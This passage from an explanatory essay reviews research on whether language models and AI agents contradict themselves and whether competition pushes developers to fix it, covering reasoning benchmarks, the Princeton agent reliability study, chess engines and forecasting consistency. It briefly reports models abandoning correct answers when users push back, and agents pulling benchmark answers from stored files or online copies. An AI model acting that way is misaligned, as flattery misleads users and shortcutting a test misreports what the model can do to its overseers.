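To test reasoning models, the researchers used less widely known problems of the same kind, in case the original was in the training data. Large reasoning models mostly averaged 30% to 60% accuracy across three problems, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20%. But accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in a problem changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on reasoning examples from an R1 model, scored 94.3% on a hard mathematics benchmark but 0.3% on this problem.

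Such fluctuations appeared both in models trained only to imitate examples of reasoning and in models also trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did better, with accuracy above 70% and only weak fluctuations, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these models had seen similar problems in training.

Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem to show how misleading prior exposure to a problem can be. The model's accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most versions of that problem, but collapsed on a close variant featuring both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem became public, showed the same pattern. The researchers note that their problems lack variety, and the study includes no model newer than mid-2025.

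### Whether newer models have closed the gap

No study covered here tests the models of late 2026 on these problems, so the best evidence comes from related tests. On the most recent of these, *Humanity's First Exam*, the top five models passed most families of similar elementary questions but failed some. They were far more consistent than DeepSeek-R1 was on the friends problem, though the tasks differ.

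*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, tended to respond to how a problem looked rather than what it required. All nine ran without extended reasoning, so the results can't show whether it would have helped.

*BrainBench* (2026) compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning on common-sense questions. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 20 to 27 points on three types of question but lowered it on several others, possibly because the model moved from a correct first answer to a wrong one as it reasoned. Across all the models tested, the share of questions answered consistently averaged 10.3 points below accuracy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 74.3% of the time, the difference was 16.3 points.

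Reasoning can also make a model less likely to repeat a wrong answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) inserted a misleading passage into questions from a graduate economics exam and gave models the exam in five rounds. The passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent between rounds, by 0.015 on the study's consistency score. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent because they repeated the same wrong answer. Reasoning didn't reduce the damage to accuracy, but when a model's answers vary, a user who asks twice has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

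Reading a model's reasoning steps may not reveal that its answers are inconsistent. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The written reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs that reached the same answer, and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did.

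Models judged paraphrased moral scenarios about as consistently with reasoning as without it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs both with and without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs to nine with reasoning on. The study also changed the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios. With reasoning on, the number of scenarios in which this changed the verdict fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. With so few scenarios, all of these changes could be due to chance.

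## Deployed agents, competition and errors that nobody checks

Competition for users might by itself make commercial models more consistent, whether or not researchers test for contradictions. Contradictions harm people who rely on a model. When customers notice the harm, or a rival points it out to them, some switch to a more consistent product. Developers who don't fix contradictions therefore lose customers, and over time the models still on sale should be the consistent ones.

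Economists make a similar argument about firms. A firm that keeps misjudging its costs loses money and eventually closes, so the survivors behave as if they had calculated well, even if some were only lucky. But this selection acts only on profit, so a firm can keep a bad habit for years if it costs nothing or someone else pays for it.

### A sure loss from two bets

The idea that contradictory beliefs can lose people money comes from the Dutch book argument, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. People whose betting odds break the rules of probability can end up accepting such a set, even if each bet looks fair to them.

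*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. If the model also traded at those odds, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 after a Democratic win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans. A trader who sold it one of each would collect $1.20 and owe at most $1, because only one party can win.

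| Winner | Trader receives | Trader pays out | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Republicans | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Another party | $1.20 | nothing | $1.20 |

The trader does not need an opinion about the election. Either ticket might have been a good purchase on its own, but buying both guarantees a loss.

A betting market selects directly against inconsistency, because a trader who offers incompatible prices loses money to anyone who notices, until the trader has little left to bet with. A chatbot doesn't bet on its answers, and when it contradicts itself, the conflicting answers often go to two different people, who each see only one of them.

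### When a contradiction costs the developer something

Competition can remove an error only if people encounter it in ordinary use, recognize it, lose something because of it and trace the loss to the product. Rabanser and colleagues recount a well-known case that met all these conditions. A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling to a funeral. It replied that customers could claim a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip, but the airline's policy ruled out refunds after travel. The customer bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that he should have checked its answer elsewhere. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

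The customer discovered the conflict only because he acted on the answer and then asked for his money. Someone who read the same answer and decided not to fly would never have known. The airline bore the loss, but a company that builds a chatbot for someone else may not share in such losses.

Many contradictions fail at least one of the conditions. Few users ask questions with stacked negations, and someone who asks a question once has nothing to compare the answer with. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, Lefkowitz (2026) complains that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT push responsibility back onto users with small-print notices telling them to check the answers. ChatGPT's notice recommends checking "important info", and Lefkowitz wonders how users are supposed to know which information that is. Users who do check may correct the mistake and carry on without telling the developer.

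Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. They also note that programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite imperfect reliability, because a person reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. This review limits the harm from an inconsistent suggestion, which also weakens the pressure to fix inconsistency. The pressure should be stronger for agents that work unattended, since nobody catches their mistakes before they take effect.

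Competition might even reward inconsistency. Models often abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, and a user who was wrong may leave the conversation satisfied. If enough customers prefer a model that gives in, a developer whose model keeps to its correct answers will lose some of them. How much this affects sales is unclear. In other uses, customers also want variety. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be consistent but nearly useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

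### Fifteen agents over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents have become more dependable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

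They used twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness: how well the agent copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

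The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately, because an average would hide rare disasters.

The most relevant measure here is outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 0.64 if it succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time. It scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, but also if it always fails.

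Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public website, shows how much this matters. The table below gives its accuracy and outcome consistency figures for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. The paper describes five attempts at each task, but these figures fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks. Haiku's accuracy of 20.5%, for example, equals 16 successes in 78 attempts. With three attempts, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for consistency and any other task scores 1, so the last two columns can be calculated.

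| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often as Haiku, yet its results varied on only two fewer tasks. Haiku scored well on consistency because it failed most tasks every time. Neighboring models in the table differ by a single task, which is little evidence for ranking them on consistency.

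Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The lag looks larger than it is, though, because the two scores have different ranges. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least reliable agent scored 0.69 for reliability but completed only 16.7% of its tasks, while the most reliable scored 0.87 and completed 74.6%. An agent that fails most of its tasks can therefore still score close to 0.7 for reliability, which leaves less room for improvement. The most reliable agent closed 58% of the gap between the least reliable agent's reliability score and a perfect one, and 70% of the equivalent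 gap in accuracy. This compares agents rather than release dates, but it suggests that reliability is improving and lags accuracy only modestly.

In the website's scores, the four most accurate agents also had the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent came fifth, at 0.80, and an agent that was right about half the time had the lowest score, 0.55. The multiple-choice tests showed the same U shape.

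Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task and so varies more between attempts. Steady failure might explain part of the pattern too, because it raises the scores of weak models. (A figure caption in the paper describes larger models as more reliable on average. Both statements can be true, since reliability also includes calibration and robustness, which generally improved with size.)

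### Objections and a correction

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency should be measured separately from accuracy, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a business. The business can give people the tasks that an agent always fails, but if the agent fails different tasks each time, nobody knows which ones to reassign.

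The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and other software could give different results. The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so the agents may have been more consistent than they would be in normal use.

Four readers found a mistake in the first version's formula for outcome consistency. It gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four attempts out of five scored no better than one that succeeded in three. Under the corrected formula, the first agent scores 0.36 and the second 0.04. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file stored with the task or from copies online, and they blocked access to both.

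Their conclusion still held after the corrections and the addition of newer models. The new models were noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. GPT-5.5's overall consistency also depended heavily on the task, at 0.84 on the airline benchmark and 0.61 on the other, according to Princeton's page on the GPT-5.5 agent.

### Chess programs that disagree with themselves

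Chess programs compete more directly than chatbots do. They play one another, every game has a clear result, and a program with a weakness that opponents can exploit loses points. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) examined Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person and rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The rules of chess make some positions equivalent. If no pawns remain and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change either player's prospects. If White and Black exchange their setups, the player to move has the same prospects as before. And if a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change Leela's rating of the position. The researchers also checked whether the rating stayed roughly the same after the move Leela recommended. The table shows how often two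 ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| After the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| After a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

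Large conflicts were rare but could be drastic. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero because White could now checkmate.

Letting the program search further ahead reduced the conflicts slowly. Eight times as much searching cut them to between a third and a sixth of their original number. If that relationship continued, cutting them to a tenth would take between 13 and 80 times as much searching.

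Conflicts were most common on the rotated boards, which came from randomly generated positions of a kind that masters seldom reach. The other checks used positions from real games. This fits the idea that competition improves a program mainly in positions that arise in real games. The comparison is imperfect, because the checks test different things and, for each rotated board, the researchers counted the largest of several differences. When they used a program to search for conflicts, it found up to nine times as many as random sampling. They note that other researchers have beaten strong Go programs with simple strategies designed for the purpose.

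Fluri and colleagues found similar conflicts in language models. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail after they added crimes to a suspect's record. A court that saw only one version of the record would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Forecasts as prices

Paleka and colleagues turned the Dutch book into a way of measuring inconsistency. A forecaster's score is the profit that a trader could be sure of making from its probabilities. They assume a market in which each purchase moves the price, so the profit is smaller than in the two-ticket example. If a model gives an event the probability *p* and its opposite the probability *q*, the sure profit in dollars is:

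profit = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Probabilities of 60% and 40% are compatible, so the profit is zero. For 60% and 60% it is about 4 cents, and for 50% and 60% it is about 1 cent, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the profit is almost 6 cents, because errors near certainty yield more profit in this market.

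The study applied ten such rules to eight models from 2024. Even o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks and more than half of the paraphrase checks.

The researchers compared these results with each model's Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy that averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome over all questions. Lower is better. Models that offered traders less profit tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The correlation was strongest for a rule about conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. For negation it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so that check alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Better models may simply improve at both consistency and accuracy, and the study compared few models.

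Accuracy scores already penalize contradictions slightly. Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election, and a model gives each a 60% chance. The squared errors are 0.16 for the winner and 0.36 for the loser, for a total of 0.52 whichever party wins. Consistent forecasts of 50% each would lower the total only slightly, to 0.50. A better-informed model that gave the winner 80% and the loser 20% would have a total of 0.08.

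A contest that scores each forecast only against the outcome therefore gives forecasters little incentive to be consistent, and none if it asks only one of the two questions. It is unclear whether any forecasting contest in 2026 scores consistency separately.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a set of related questions, then adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule the program used, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules, or more accurate. Similarly, a developer that repaired only the contradictions customers complained about could fix those without making the model more consistent elsewhere or more accurate.

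### Do contradictions survive where nobody tests?

New tests keep revealing failures in models that do well on old ones, as CRTBench's logical rewrites did with GPT-5.4-mini. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* describes a different kind of failure. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, ran several models on 711 office tasks that it had kept unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 3.7 to 8.7 points below the older GPT-5.5, depending on the model and setting, although Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests. These results measure accuracy rather than consistency, and Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that public tests miss things. Still, they show that a new release can improve on public tests while getting worse at other tasks.

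Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarizes similar results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

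Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, disputes the conclusion people often draw from such results. Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify and is improving quickly on nearly all of them, and that skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to them.

Neither side's evidence measures consistency, because a model can write a weak research paper without contradicting itself, or a good one that it contradicts the next day. Some tasks are hard to grade but easy to test for contradictions. Judging a philosophical essay takes an expert, but a program can check whether a model gives the same yes-or-no verdict on the essay when asked twice. Fluri and colleagues designed their method for cases like this, where nobody knows the right answer but two incompatible answers prove that at least one is wrong. If contradictions persist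 in open-ended work, the reason may be more that people pay them little attention than that they are hard to measure.

Continuing reports of failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers often choose questions that models get wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did for their test of elementary questions. Suppose a team writes 1,000 pairs of questions, finds that a model contradicts itself on 20 of them and publishes those 20 as a test. If the next release fails 10 of the 20, it fails 50% of the test, although it may fail little more than 1% of all 1,000 pairs. A test that every model passes also attracts less interest and may go unpublished. New tests would therefore keep showing failures even if contradictions were becoming rare.

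Many published failures disappear in later models. Several early model families scored below chance on negated questions, while Llama 3 70B gave compatible answers to more than 90% of negated pairs in a later test. But a failure can also disappear because the published questions entered the next model's training data, which may have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the problem about Alice's brothers and sisters.

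According to Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, tasks that a model failed on every attempt remained failures after an upgrade 93% to 99% of the time. Upgrades and higher reasoning settings mostly fixed tasks that the model had sometimes passed. If that were general, new releases would remove variation first and leave the mistakes a model makes every time, so models would become consistent faster than they became correct.

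The Princeton airline results don't follow this pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the number of tasks the model failed every time dropped from seven or eight to two or three, while the number with mixed results fell only from six to five. The sample is very small, and the comparison spans more than one upgrade because GPT-5.4 came between the two models. Still, the results suggest that Toloka's finding may not apply everywhere.

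### Whether use causes the improvement

A widely used model may be more consistent than its predecessor for reasons other than its users' influence. The newer model usually has different training data and post-training, and its developer has probably run more tests of its own.

The Princeton study shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably, while consistency improved little. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the first two but can't confirm it because the companies keep their methods secret. Customers may have demanded those qualities, or developers may have chosen them for their own reasons. Reliability also rose more on the airline tasks than on GAIA. That would fit the selection argument, since companies pay for customer service agents. But the airline tasks also leave an agent fewer ways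 to go wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues consider a possible explanation.

A developer with records of complaints could test whether they reduce contradictions. It could collect contradictions that users had reported in one model, match each with a similar one that only its own staff had found, and check both sets in the next release. If both sets shrank equally, general improvement would be the likelier cause. If only the reported contradictions disappeared, complaints would probably be the cause. That result would show only that the developer responds to complaints. Showing that competition matters would also require evidence that customers leave products that contradict themselves.
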